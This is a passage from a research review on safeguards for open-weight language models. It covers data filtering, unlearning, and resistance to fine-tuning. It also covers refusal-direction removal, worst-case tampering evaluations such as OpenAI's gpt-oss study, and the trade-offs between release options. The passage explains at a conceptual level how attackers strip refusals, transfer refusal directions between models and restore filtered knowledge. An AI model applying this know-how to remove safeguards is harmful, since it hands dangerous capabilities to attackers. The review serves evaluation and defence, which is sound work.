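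Finally, the developer checks what the model has lost. WMDP-Bio is a poor test of this because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version, in which they never show the model the options together and instead measure the probability it assigns to each one. The filtered models scored no better than chance on it. Tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense showed no apparent net decline outside biology.

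Other developers have had less success. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe an Anthropic experiment that removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The filtering reduced the model's above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by a third. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found the filtering used for gpt-oss ineffective, and note that developers often don't disclose how much data they removed.

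Some developers have not yet tried to filter by type of harm. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content from a new model's training text. The model's developer leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future models.

### Resistance to attacks on the weights and activations

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with the best defenses added after pretraining. TAR gave inconsistent results after 1,000 steps in its developers' tests.

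The researchers did not test refusal removal, because their models had no refusal training. In their closest test, they searched for changes to the activations that would make a model answer correctly. These changes worked surprisingly well on ordinary multiple-choice questions but failed when the model could not see the answer options. The researchers suspect that the changes relied on general tricks for multiple-choice tests and did not recover the missing biology knowledge.

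### Filtering at different model sizes

Follow-up studies from 2026 trained models of many sizes to see whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. None of their models had more than five billion parameters, so the models in *Deep Ignorance* remain the largest in these experiments.

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because small models have too few dangerous abilities to measure. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Removing whole medical documents from the training data made the largest model predict medical text as badly as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Removing individual medical words and passages instead made it as bad as one trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. This finer method also keeps more useful text, since an article on hydroponics might lose only its remarks about food poisoning.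 Both methods worked better on larger models.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend up to five billion parameters when they removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language but kept virology. They suggest that small models mostly learn how language works, which any text can teach, while larger models also learn details of a subject that a filtered model can't get elsewhere. The trend is less certain for the largest models because the researchers trained each one only once.

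Filtering can lose much of its benefit when it misses documents. When Roland and colleagues labeled only half of the training data, the filtered model predicted text on the subjects it was meant to lack as well as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training. With their own method, the model did only as well as an unfiltered model after 60% of its training. The method directs what the model learns about each subject into a separate module, which the developer can delete before release. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) also argues that localizing knowledge this way helps when some harmful examples are mislabeled.

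Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses.

### Knowledge that unlearning hides

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge a model has already acquired. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations when it processes text on the unwanted subject. The two defenses performed about equally well before any fine-tuning.

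When the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the circuit-broken models quickly recovered their knowledge of the unwanted biology, while the filtered models did not improve. The articles evidently did not teach the subject, so the circuit-broken models must have had the knowledge all along. This recovery is especially worrying because the attacker needs no specialist text. A user who adapts the model for an innocent purpose could even cause it by accident.

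Another unlearning method, RMU, pushes the activations for unwanted text towards a random vector. On Rathi and Radford's largest model, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore medical knowledge after the finer kind of filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after whole-document filtering. The advantage of filtering over unlearning depends heavily on the method and the test.

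Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined the two approaches by suppressing knowledge during pretraining. They first removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one:

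| Defense | 113 million parameters | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Removing individual tokens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Removing documents, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Removing documents, with suppression | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression made the attack about 20 times as long as removing documents alone did. Suppression was also more effective in larger models, although the researchers changed its strength for the largest one. The attack on that model was still short, at 2.09 million tokens, or about 0.01% of the text used to pretrain it.

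O'Brien and colleagues mixed deliberately incorrect biology documents into the final phase of training and found no convincing improvement over filtering. In some cases, the false documents raised the filtered models' scores on the biology tests.

### Teaching the missing knowledge

An attacker can try to teach a filtered model the knowledge left out of its training data, and the computing is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one of the 10,000-step attacks in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues present the 10,000 steps as a measure of resistance, but Maiwald and colleagues treat them as enough to reverse the safeguard.

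Maiwald and colleagues experimented on models that process protein sequences instead of language. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins' properties, but had little effect on their predictions for other proteins. The damage grew with model size, up to three billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80, even in the largest model.

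Both estimates assume that the attacker already has suitable training data. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting this data to be the main obstacle, since the full set of WMDP tests and documents cost over $200,000 to make. Data on genuinely dangerous methods might be even harder to assemble, because it would require experts willing to help. Nobody has measured how good the data would have to be. Filtering at least forces an attacker to find such data, which removing refusals does not require.

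Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether missing knowledge makes a model slow to learn at all. They offer a model with a single weight $a$, which answers $ax$ to an input $x$ that is either 1 or −1. The right answer is $x$ itself. If $a = 0$, the model always answers zero, so its output contains no information about the right answer. Its error is

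$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}(a - 1)^2,$$

which has a gradient of −1 at $a = 0$. One training step of size 1 therefore sets $a$ to 1, and the model is now always right. It began with no knowledge but was perfectly prepared to acquire it.

An attacker can rewrite the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models so that they behave identically but learn at a different speed, as with defenses that try to slow fine-tuning. After a short attack, the filtered model answered 58.5% of its training questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered one. Rewriting the filtered model before the attack raised its score to 69.3%. A different rewrite slowed the unfiltered model so much that it learned less than the filtered one.

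Rosati and colleagues conclude that the apparent resistance was an artifact of how the developers stored the weights. Their evidence doesn't fully support this. They ran each attack three times for a few hundred steps, far fewer than O'Brien and colleagues did. On new questions, the rewritten filtered model still scored 54.0% against 60.0% for the unfiltered model, although a gap of that size could be chance. They also didn't rewrite the unfiltered model in this comparison, and doing so might have sped up its learning too. Still, the results show that a developer can't infer from missing knowledge alone that relearning will be slow. They don't affect the case for filtering as a defense against refusal removal, because rewriting the weights without training adds no knowledge.

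### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

Someone can also give a filtered model the missing information in the prompt or through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well. Models with circuit breaking mostly could not use the abstract, so the researchers recommend combining filtering with circuit breaking. No defense they tested withstood fine-tuning followed by questions that included the abstract.

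They point out that a person who can find the right document could also read it without a model's help. This limits the harm when the document states the answer outright, as these abstracts did. The test doesn't measure how much a filtered model could help someone combine several difficult papers or put them into practice.

### Safety pretraining under refusal removal

Safety pretraining tries to teach a model safe behavior from the start of training instead of adding it at the end. An earlier project of that name released several versions of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained with a different mix of safety measures. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) uses these versions to test which measures survive refusal removal.

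The researchers tested ten models, including some ordinary ones for comparison, before and after removing refusals. Each of the resulting 20 systems received 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. The versions of SmolLM2 trained only on text rated safe lost many of their refusals. Adding unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary text produced the most refusals before removal, but many of these disappeared afterwards. Versions that also had tags marking harmful text, or example refusals, lost fewer. The version with all of these measures lost the fewest refusals of any safety-pretrained model.

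The researchers think that combining measures spreads the safety signal across more of the model's activations. That fits Labunets's finding that more varied refusals are harder to remove with one direction. But the attack may have been weak. As the paper describes it, the method subtracts the average of each group of prompts before looking for a direction, which cancels the difference that usually defines a refusal direction. Qwen3 lost no refusals in this test either, although abliterated Qwen3 models exist. The study also measured only whether models refused, not whether their answers to harmful prompts were useful.

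O'Brien and colleagues tested models from the same safety-pretraining project and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. A model can learn those tendencies from almost any text.

Developers can still add refusals to a filtered model. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained on data with medical words and passages removed refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and hardly ever refused other questions. The model trained on data with whole documents removed learned the distinction poorly and refused many ordinary requests. Refusals can discourage casual misuse, and an attacker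 who removes them from a filtered model still has a model that knows little about the subject.

### Cyber skills and defensive uses

Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge forms a separate body of text. Much of what the *Deep Ignorance* filter targeted appears in specialist biology papers, which a developer can remove without losing ordinary science. Filtering is also more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Casper and colleagues report that it has failed to produce durable safeguards for some niche scientific topics. A model may be able to work out a small missing piece from what it knows about the rest of the subject.

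Cyber skills are harder to separate from ordinary programming skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses coding as its example of the conflict between safety and usefulness, because the same ability serves legitimate programmers and attackers. A model that can find bugs in a program can also find security flaws, even if its training data included nothing about hacking. Removing that ability would make the model much less useful for programming.

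Roland and colleagues successfully filtered cybersecurity papers from the training data, but they measured how well the models predicted other such papers, and the models still learned from a large collection of ordinary code. The experiment therefore doesn't show that filtering would make a model worse at breaking into a computer.

A cyber filter would also remove text that defenders need. *RedSage* (2026) describes a cybersecurity assistant and the 28,637 documents collected for it from public sources, including tutorials on ethical hacking and accounts of authorized security tests. Defenders study such material to learn how attacks work. Because it is public, an attacker could also assemble training data for cyber skills more easily than for biological weapons, which would weaken the main obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues rely on.

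Filtering has drawbacks in biology too. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, removing medical documents made the right answers to biology questions less probable, and removing individual medical tokens had more than twice that effect. Neither method had much effect on answers about other subjects. Roland and colleagues note that making vaccines requires some of the same knowledge as making biological weapons, so a strict filter could hinder people working on protection.

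A developer could keep a complete version of a model on its own servers for approved users and release a filtered version to the public. Using the modules that Roland and colleagues propose, it could produce both in a single training run. In their experiment with five combinations of subjects, this took a fifth of the compute needed to train a separate model for each combination. Researchers who need to run a model on their own machines would still have only the filtered version.

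The same methods can remove knowledge of any subject, dangerous or not. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that filtering can be used to suppress targeted information. If someone filters or manipulates a public dataset, the change can also affect the models of other developers who unknowingly train on it.

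## Testing a model as an attacker would alter it

A developer who filters training data or hardens refusals still has to find out how dangerous the model becomes once someone alters it. Testing only the released version can't show this, because a refusal and a lack of ability both show up as a failed answer.

The released version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its knowledge of the subject. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained a copy that did answer, and it scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. Part of the gain came from extra training in biology.

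### Refusal and ability in security tests

In *Ablating Safety* (May 2026), Isaac and Gervais call refusal a measurement confounder, meaning something that distorts a measurement of something else. The problem is common in cybersecurity, where authorized testers and attackers make similar requests. The paper proposes measuring separately how often a model refuses, attempts and succeeds at security tasks, how well it does on ordinary tasks, and how often it complies with harmful requests outside authorized work.

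They tried this on three Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using 30 security tasks, 20 ordinary tasks and 10 harmful requests. These are some of the averages:

| Version | Security tasks refused | Security score | Ordinary score | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 17% | 0.46 | 0.74 | 10% |
| Random direction removed | 11% | 0.47 | 0.76 | 10% |
| Refusal direction removed | 11% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 47% |
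| Fine-tuned on security tasks | 0% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 13% |

On the security tasks, removing the refusal direction reduced refusals no more than removing a random one. The two differed only on the harmful requests, where removing the refusal direction raised compliance to 47% and removing the random one left it at 10%. An evaluator who had tested only security tasks might have concluded that removing the refusal direction had no effect.

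The fine-tuned score also overstates how much ability the refusals hid. The unaltered models refused 17% of the security tasks, so answering all of those perfectly would have raised their average score by at most 0.17, to 0.63. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.87, so more than half of the gain had another cause. The models may have learned the subject from the 240 training examples, or only the form of answer that the scoring rules rewarded. When the researchers checked four code repairs by running them, the unaltered model passed one and the fine-tuned model passed two.

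### OpenAI's worst-case study

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss-120b. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and could collect specialist data and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

The researchers altered a nearly finished version of the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Rewarding compliance with harmful requests brought refusals close to zero, and scores on a test of science questions held up. They then trained for dangerous capabilities in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they taught the model to search the web while answering and gave it specialist questions, including some about errors in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag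 challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and blocked websites that published the solutions.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model, with web browsing.

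The cybersecurity training had very little effect. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and no model broke into any of five simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

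According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these results and concluded that the altered model did not reach the High threshold in either area. OpenAI also judged that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

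The answer to the second question depended partly on which models had been released. SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528. Two more open-weight models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out after SecureBio finished its assessment. OpenAI tested these itself and found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them. They may also have underestimated the absolute danger of gpt-oss, because they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not try to restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

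Before release, SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, which evaluates AI models, examined the method as outside reviewers and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It added a test based on unpublished laboratory protocols and separately reported failures caused by refusals. The reviewers had also suggested allowing the model repeated attempts on every test, but OpenAI did not do so on all of them because it expected little gain. OpenAI set the threshold and made the decision itself, so the reviewers could improve only the evidence.

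### What developers report

Few developers have published anything similar. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten language models released in 2025, each the most downloaded from its organization. They found reports of deliberate tampering tests only in the gpt-oss documentation. To their knowledge, gpt-oss was also the only frontier open-weight model for which a developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They note that other developers may have run tests without mentioning them. Their survey used download figures from October 15, 2025, so it does not cover models released in 2026.

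Some of those later models went through other checks before their weights were released. Tse and colleagues write that vetted security partners first evaluated GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, that wider access followed, and that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Under their framework, testing for dangerous capabilities under adversarial fine-tuning is a necessary step for any open-weight release.

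Government agencies evaluated the cyber abilities of Kimi K3 before its developer, Moonshot, released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. For comparison, they tested closed US models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so the safeguards did not lower the scores. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. This kind of evaluation reduces the risk of mistaking the effect of a safeguard for a lack of skill. It would take a separate experiment to measure how much more capability an attacker could gain by training the model further.

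Developers largely decide whether to publish their safety test results. According to a critical article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, developers measure safety privately, against their own standards, and need not publish the results. A US executive order of June 2, 2026, directed agencies to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release and to develop a classified benchmarking process. Outside researchers could not use classified scores to compare models, though the scores could inform officials. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) points out that laws in California and the EU require some disclosure, but mainly of how developers manage risk.

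### Setting the attacker's budget

These tests have no standard procedure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that assessing the worst case for an open-weight model requires malicious fine-tuning, but that it remains unclear how to estimate that worst case rigorously.

A sound test begins with a description of the attacker. Zhang proposes specifying six of the attacker's attributes before the evaluation starts: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers similarly register their plans before a trial, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Without this description, "the safeguard held" could mean that it stopped a student for an afternoon or a funded team for a year.

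If $C(a)$ is the altered model's score on dangerous tasks after attack $a$, the worst case for a budget $B$ is

$$C_{\max}(B) = \max_{a:\ \text{cost}(a)\,\leq\,B} C(a).$$

Suppose a model, as released, solves 5% of the tasks because it refuses most of them. Removing its refusals costs $5,000 and raises the score to 40%, and specialist training for $500,000 raises it to 55%. In this invented example, one score is not enough because the worst case is 40% for an attacker with $10,000 and 55% for one with $1 million.

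The test budget should match that of the best-funded attacker who might plausibly publish an altered copy, not that of the average user. Tse and colleagues divide attackers into four groups, from ordinary users who run published tools to well-resourced organizations, and warn that ordinary users can download what a professional team has altered.

The evaluation should also include the number of attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional security challenges. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine could make that many, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

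Even a well-funded evaluation can only set a lower bound on $C_{\max}$, since nobody can try every attack. Tse and colleagues describe tampering tests as giving upper bounds on worst-case behavior, but that holds only if the attacker has nothing better than what the testers tried. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

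### Choosing attacks and measurements

Tests should include at least fine-tuning and refusal removal, because defenses that resist one often fail against the other. Casper and colleagues add pruning (deleting parts of a network), compression, and merging the model with another. All of these can weaken safeguards, but research on tamper resistance has concentrated on fine-tuning. Testing every combination would be impractical, and researchers do not yet know which attacks they can safely leave out.

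Each attack also needs tuning for the model it is used on, as in *TamperBench*, because an attack's failure with default settings is weak evidence that the model resists it. Testing a smaller model from the same family to save money can also be misleading. In a preliminary experiment by Hossain and colleagues, harmful fine-tuning brought the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to a harmfulness score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

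A low refusal rate shows only that the model answers, so evaluators need tasks that require the harmful skill, or harmless tasks that depend on the same knowledge. They should also measure general ability. When Hossain and colleagues set no limit on how much ability the model could lose, the fine-tuning that made Qwen3-8B look most harmful also cut its score on a knowledge test from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged may produce alarming text with no practical use.

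Evaluators should report a model's general ability next to its harmful score, rather than use it only to discard damaged models, because an attacker who wants help with one task may not care if the model has become worse at everything else. They should compare a defended model with the version that had no defense, so that they also count damage done by the defense itself.

Different ways of judging replies agree only moderately. Hossain and colleagues compared StrongREJECT with three other measures of harmfulness after tampering and found correlations of 0.54 to 0.71. Using two or more judges shows how much a result depends on the choice of judge. People should also check a sample of replies, especially where the judges disagree. OpenAI compared its automatic grader for the biological threat questions with a biosecurity expert, then adjusted the scoring. Some tasks avoid this problem, such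 as capture-the-flag exercises, where a program can check whether the model found the hidden text.

### Adding directions from earlier models

Refusal directions found on older models would probably have changed little in the gpt-oss study, because reinforcement learning had already brought refusals close to zero. They matter when a developer claims that a safeguard is hard to remove, because that claim depends on the easiest method that works for an attacker.

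In the earlier example, searching for a native direction on a hardened model took 400 units of effort, and fitting a map from another model took 5. A developer who tested only native directions would report that an attack takes 400 units, even if the map worked. One of the hardened Llama 2 models that Abbas and colleagues studied was likewise more vulnerable to the ordinary model's direction than to its own.

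A developer can test donors in order of how closely they are related to the new model, starting with the version from just before the defense was added, then the previous public release, then a well-studied model from another company, which would need an alignment map. This should take the developer little work, since it already has its own older models and a collection of harmful test requests. The developer should report results for the undefended version separately, because the attacker may not have it.

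Each borrowed direction needs the same controls as in the transfer experiments: the native direction at equal strength, random directions and, where there is an alignment map, a second map fitted on mismatched prompts. If the borrowed direction removes many refusals but the native one removes few, the defense has probably only hidden the refusal direction. Isaac and Gervais add that if random directions produce the same result, the refusal direction has not been validated.

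### Dating the result

Even a careful test of a released model can be out of date within a week, because attacks can improve while the weights stay the same. *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a fixed string of text that gets past the model's refusals on many different requests. It also notes that the developer cannot patch copies already released, so a string like this, once shared, works on them indefinitely.

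A later release in the same family could also serve as a donor, and might yield a cleaner refusal direction than any available when the older model was tested, as the hardened Llama 2 did for its relatives. Comparisons also become outdated. No model in OpenAI's 2025 study could break into a simulated network without hints, but in the 2026 evaluation reported by TechInformed, an open-weight model completed a simulated network attack, though on a different test.

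*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist that would make such changes easier to follow. Developers would record the evaluation date, the number of test prompts, the judge model, and whether they repeated the safety tests after further training. For tampering tests, the record should also list the attacks, the budget and the donor models, so that a later team can rerun the test and add whatever is new.

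Tse and colleagues recommend retesting whenever the developer changes the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. An open-weight model also needs retesting when someone publishes a stronger attack or a promising new donor, even if its weights haven't changed. The developer can then correct any outdated claim about the safeguard before relying on the same defense in its next model.

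## What the evidence means for releasing weights

After testing an altered copy of its model, a developer deciding whether to publish the weights should assume that someone will remove the refusals. At least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 models in *TamperBench*, and copies of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed appeared within days of its release. INSEP and extended-refusal training resisted refusal removal well, but only on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and their developers did not test them against fine-tuning.

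On this assumption, whether a direction from an older model works on the new one matters little to the release decision. A working direction may let someone make the first copy without refusals sooner or with less effort, but if it fails, an attacker can get much the same result by estimating a direction from the new model itself or by fine-tuning it. Transfer should change a developer's mind only when the case for release depends on the claim that the refusals are unusually hard to remove.

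### The argument for judging the stripped model

The argument that release should depend on what the stripped model can do runs as follows:

1. Someone will remove the refusals from the released weights.
2. The developer cannot recall or repair copies that people have already downloaded.
3. Removing the refusals leaves most of the model's abilities intact.
4. The developer should therefore base its decision on what the model can do without refusals, not on how the released version behaves.

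The forecast that someone will remove a model's refusals is most likely to be right for popular models. People may ignore an obscure model, but its developer can't count on it staying obscure, because the weights remain available for as long as anyone keeps a copy. To expect a hardened model to keep its refusals, a developer would need evidence that the defense will hold for years against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

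Casper and colleagues note that withdrawing a model can still make it much less accessible, even though existing copies keep circulating. A takedown may therefore stop casual users, as hosting enforcement sometimes does, but not someone who already has the files.

Removing refusals left scores on most knowledge tests almost unchanged, though models with extended-refusal training were a partial exception. Judging a model by what it can do without refusals may be too lenient, because an attacker can also train it on new material. The assessment should include what the model could do after any training a plausible attacker could afford.

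If a model can't do anything dangerous without its refusals, this argument is no reason to withhold it, however easily the refusals can be removed. Refusal training is still worthwhile, because many people use open-weight models through somebody else's website or app and never touch the weights.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose a similar policy, in which developers release a model's weights only with credible evidence that the risks are manageable. They warn against treating all open-weight models alike. Among the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times as large as others, so a rule strict enough for the largest would be pointless for the smallest.

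### Marginal risk and available alternatives

A common reply is that a model's absolute ability is the wrong measure. If attackers can already download something equally capable, one more release changes little. What counts is the marginal risk, meaning the harm that the release adds to what would have happened anyway. Using the worst-case score for an attacker with budget $B$, a developer could estimate the added capability as

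$$\Delta(B) = C_{\max}^{\text{new}}(B) - C_{\max}^{\text{available}}(B),$$

where the last term is the best score the same attacker could get from models that are already available. If the new model solves 40% of a set of dangerous tasks after alteration and the best alternative solves 36%, the release adds 4 percentage points. OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it released gpt-oss.

The reply is sound for a single release, but a limit on marginal risk can fail when several releases add up. Suppose each developer may raise the share of tasks attackers can solve with available models by up to 5 points. One release raises it from 36% to 40%, and the next developer starts from 40% and raises it to 44%. After ten such releases, attackers can solve 76% of the tasks, although every developer stayed within the limit. A fixed ceiling would prevent this only if every developer observed it.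 Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

Some people apply the same reasoning to closed models. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making cyber threats faster, larger and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed that nobody can now restrict powerful offensive abilities to well-meaning users, because freely available models have nearly caught up with closed ones. Whether that settles the matter depends on how large the remaining gap is.

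### The gap between open and closed models

The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on its general capabilities index by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap looks larger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months on October 16. AISI estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

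The choice of test accounts for some of the variation. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of roughly four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Public questions can end up in training data, so public scores may overstate open models' abilities.

Open models trail the best closed models by several months, so publishing the weights of the best closed model today would give attackers its abilities months before they could expect them from another open model. This weakens the claim that withholding a leading model is pointless. Publishing a model that only matches what people can already download would help attackers much less. Any estimate of the delay has to use the gap for the relevant skill, because a model that trails by four months on average may trail by seven at finding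 security flaws.

Most of the capable open models, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, come from China. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should therefore make safer open-weight models a national priority, because otherwise it will cede the field to China. Safer American models could help companies that want safety, but they would do little to stop attackers, who can choose the least safe model available.

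### What is known about misuse

Uren summarizes a warning from the Five Eyes agencies, which believe AI is making attacks easier for malicious users and shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. The agencies want organizations to prepare.

The warning supports the view that attackers can get capable models. It isn't evidence that anyone has removed a model's refusals to carry out an attack, and an attacker may not need to remove them. When the nonprofit SaferAI gave the unaltered GLM-5.2 a set of offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks, the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

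In October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3, an open model, to develop attacks on Firefox from its published security fixes. Mozilla, which makes the browser, publishes the code of a fix before the update reaches users, so anyone can study it and work out the flaw. The model turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A practised team would spend about that much on the computing needed to remove the model's refusals. Removing refusals is therefore a minor expense for an attacker who wants several exploits, and reusing a direction found on an older model could save only part of it.

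### Benefits that depend on open weights

Defenders can use the same abilities. A browser maker could run GLM-5.3 on its own fixes to find out which ones to ship urgently. But the attacker in this example needs only one flaw that users haven't yet patched, so the defender has to get every fix to every user. Defenders gain most when they have the model first, which is a reason to stage a release rather than publish the weights to everyone at once.

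Some security defenders use models with their refusals removed because hosted models refuse legitimate work. 商傳媒 reports that the start-up selling such a version of GLM-5.3 was evidently targeting developers frustrated by the caution of mainstream models. A host could meet part of this demand by relaxing refusals for security testers whose identity it has checked.

The research that open weights allow is harder to replace. Almost every experiment on refusal directions, transfer and tamper resistance used models whose activations outsiders could read and change. Casper and colleagues write that the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Most of the experiments used models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, so they could still have been done if only the largest models had been withheld. But results on small models often fail to carry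 over to large ones, and researchers would then need a company's permission to check.

The economic case for releasing weights is plausible but poorly measured. In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged US lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, partly because they lower the cost of AI (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Banks and retailers also like to control where their data goes. Özcan and colleagues cite a study projecting that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% of national GDP in the long run, but they acknowledge that this figure is for ordinary software and that few studies have looked at open-weight models.

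Open weights can also limit the concentration of power, because a company that sells access can raise its prices, cut customers off or decide what everyone may ask. Restrictions on release could strengthen such companies. In September 2026, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its rules for reviewing advanced models, which it had shown only to selected companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The organizations argued that the secrecy entrenched the biggest laboratories.

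This objection is strong against secret criteria and against letting leading companies decide what their rivals may publish, but weaker against a public standard that applies to everyone. Open weights also spread power unevenly, since a model like GLM-5.3 needs data-center hardware that most people can't afford.

### Release options against a transferable attack

A developer has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A transferable attack here means one that uses a refusal direction found on an older model.

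| Option | Effect on the attack | Control the developer keeps | What outsiders give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | None | None over existing copies | Nothing |
| Staged or delayed release | Postpones it until the weights are public | Full control until then | Early access to the weights |
| Weights for vetted users only | Limits it to approved users, unless a copy leaks | Contracts and a list of recipients | Access for anyone without approval |
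| Release of a filtered model | None on refusals, but the model lacks the filtered knowledge | Any complete version kept on its own servers | Use of that knowledge |
| Hosted access only | Prevents users from carrying it out | Logs, filters, account closures and repairs | Private use and research on internals |

Hosted access is the only option that reliably blocks the attack, because users can't reach the activations. They can still try to get around refusals with prompts or paid fine-tuning, but the host can watch for both and respond.

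Vetted access depends on every recipient's security, because one leaked copy amounts to a full release. It also gives someone the power to choose who gets the model. The developer could reduce the danger of a leak by letting approved researchers work on its own machines, where they can read and change activations but can't take the weights away.

Developers who release a filtered model assume that attackers will remove its refusals, so they try to make the resulting model less useful to attackers. Filtering suits some biological knowledge better than cyber skills. Developers can also combine options, for example by giving defenders hosted access to the complete model before publishing a filtered one.

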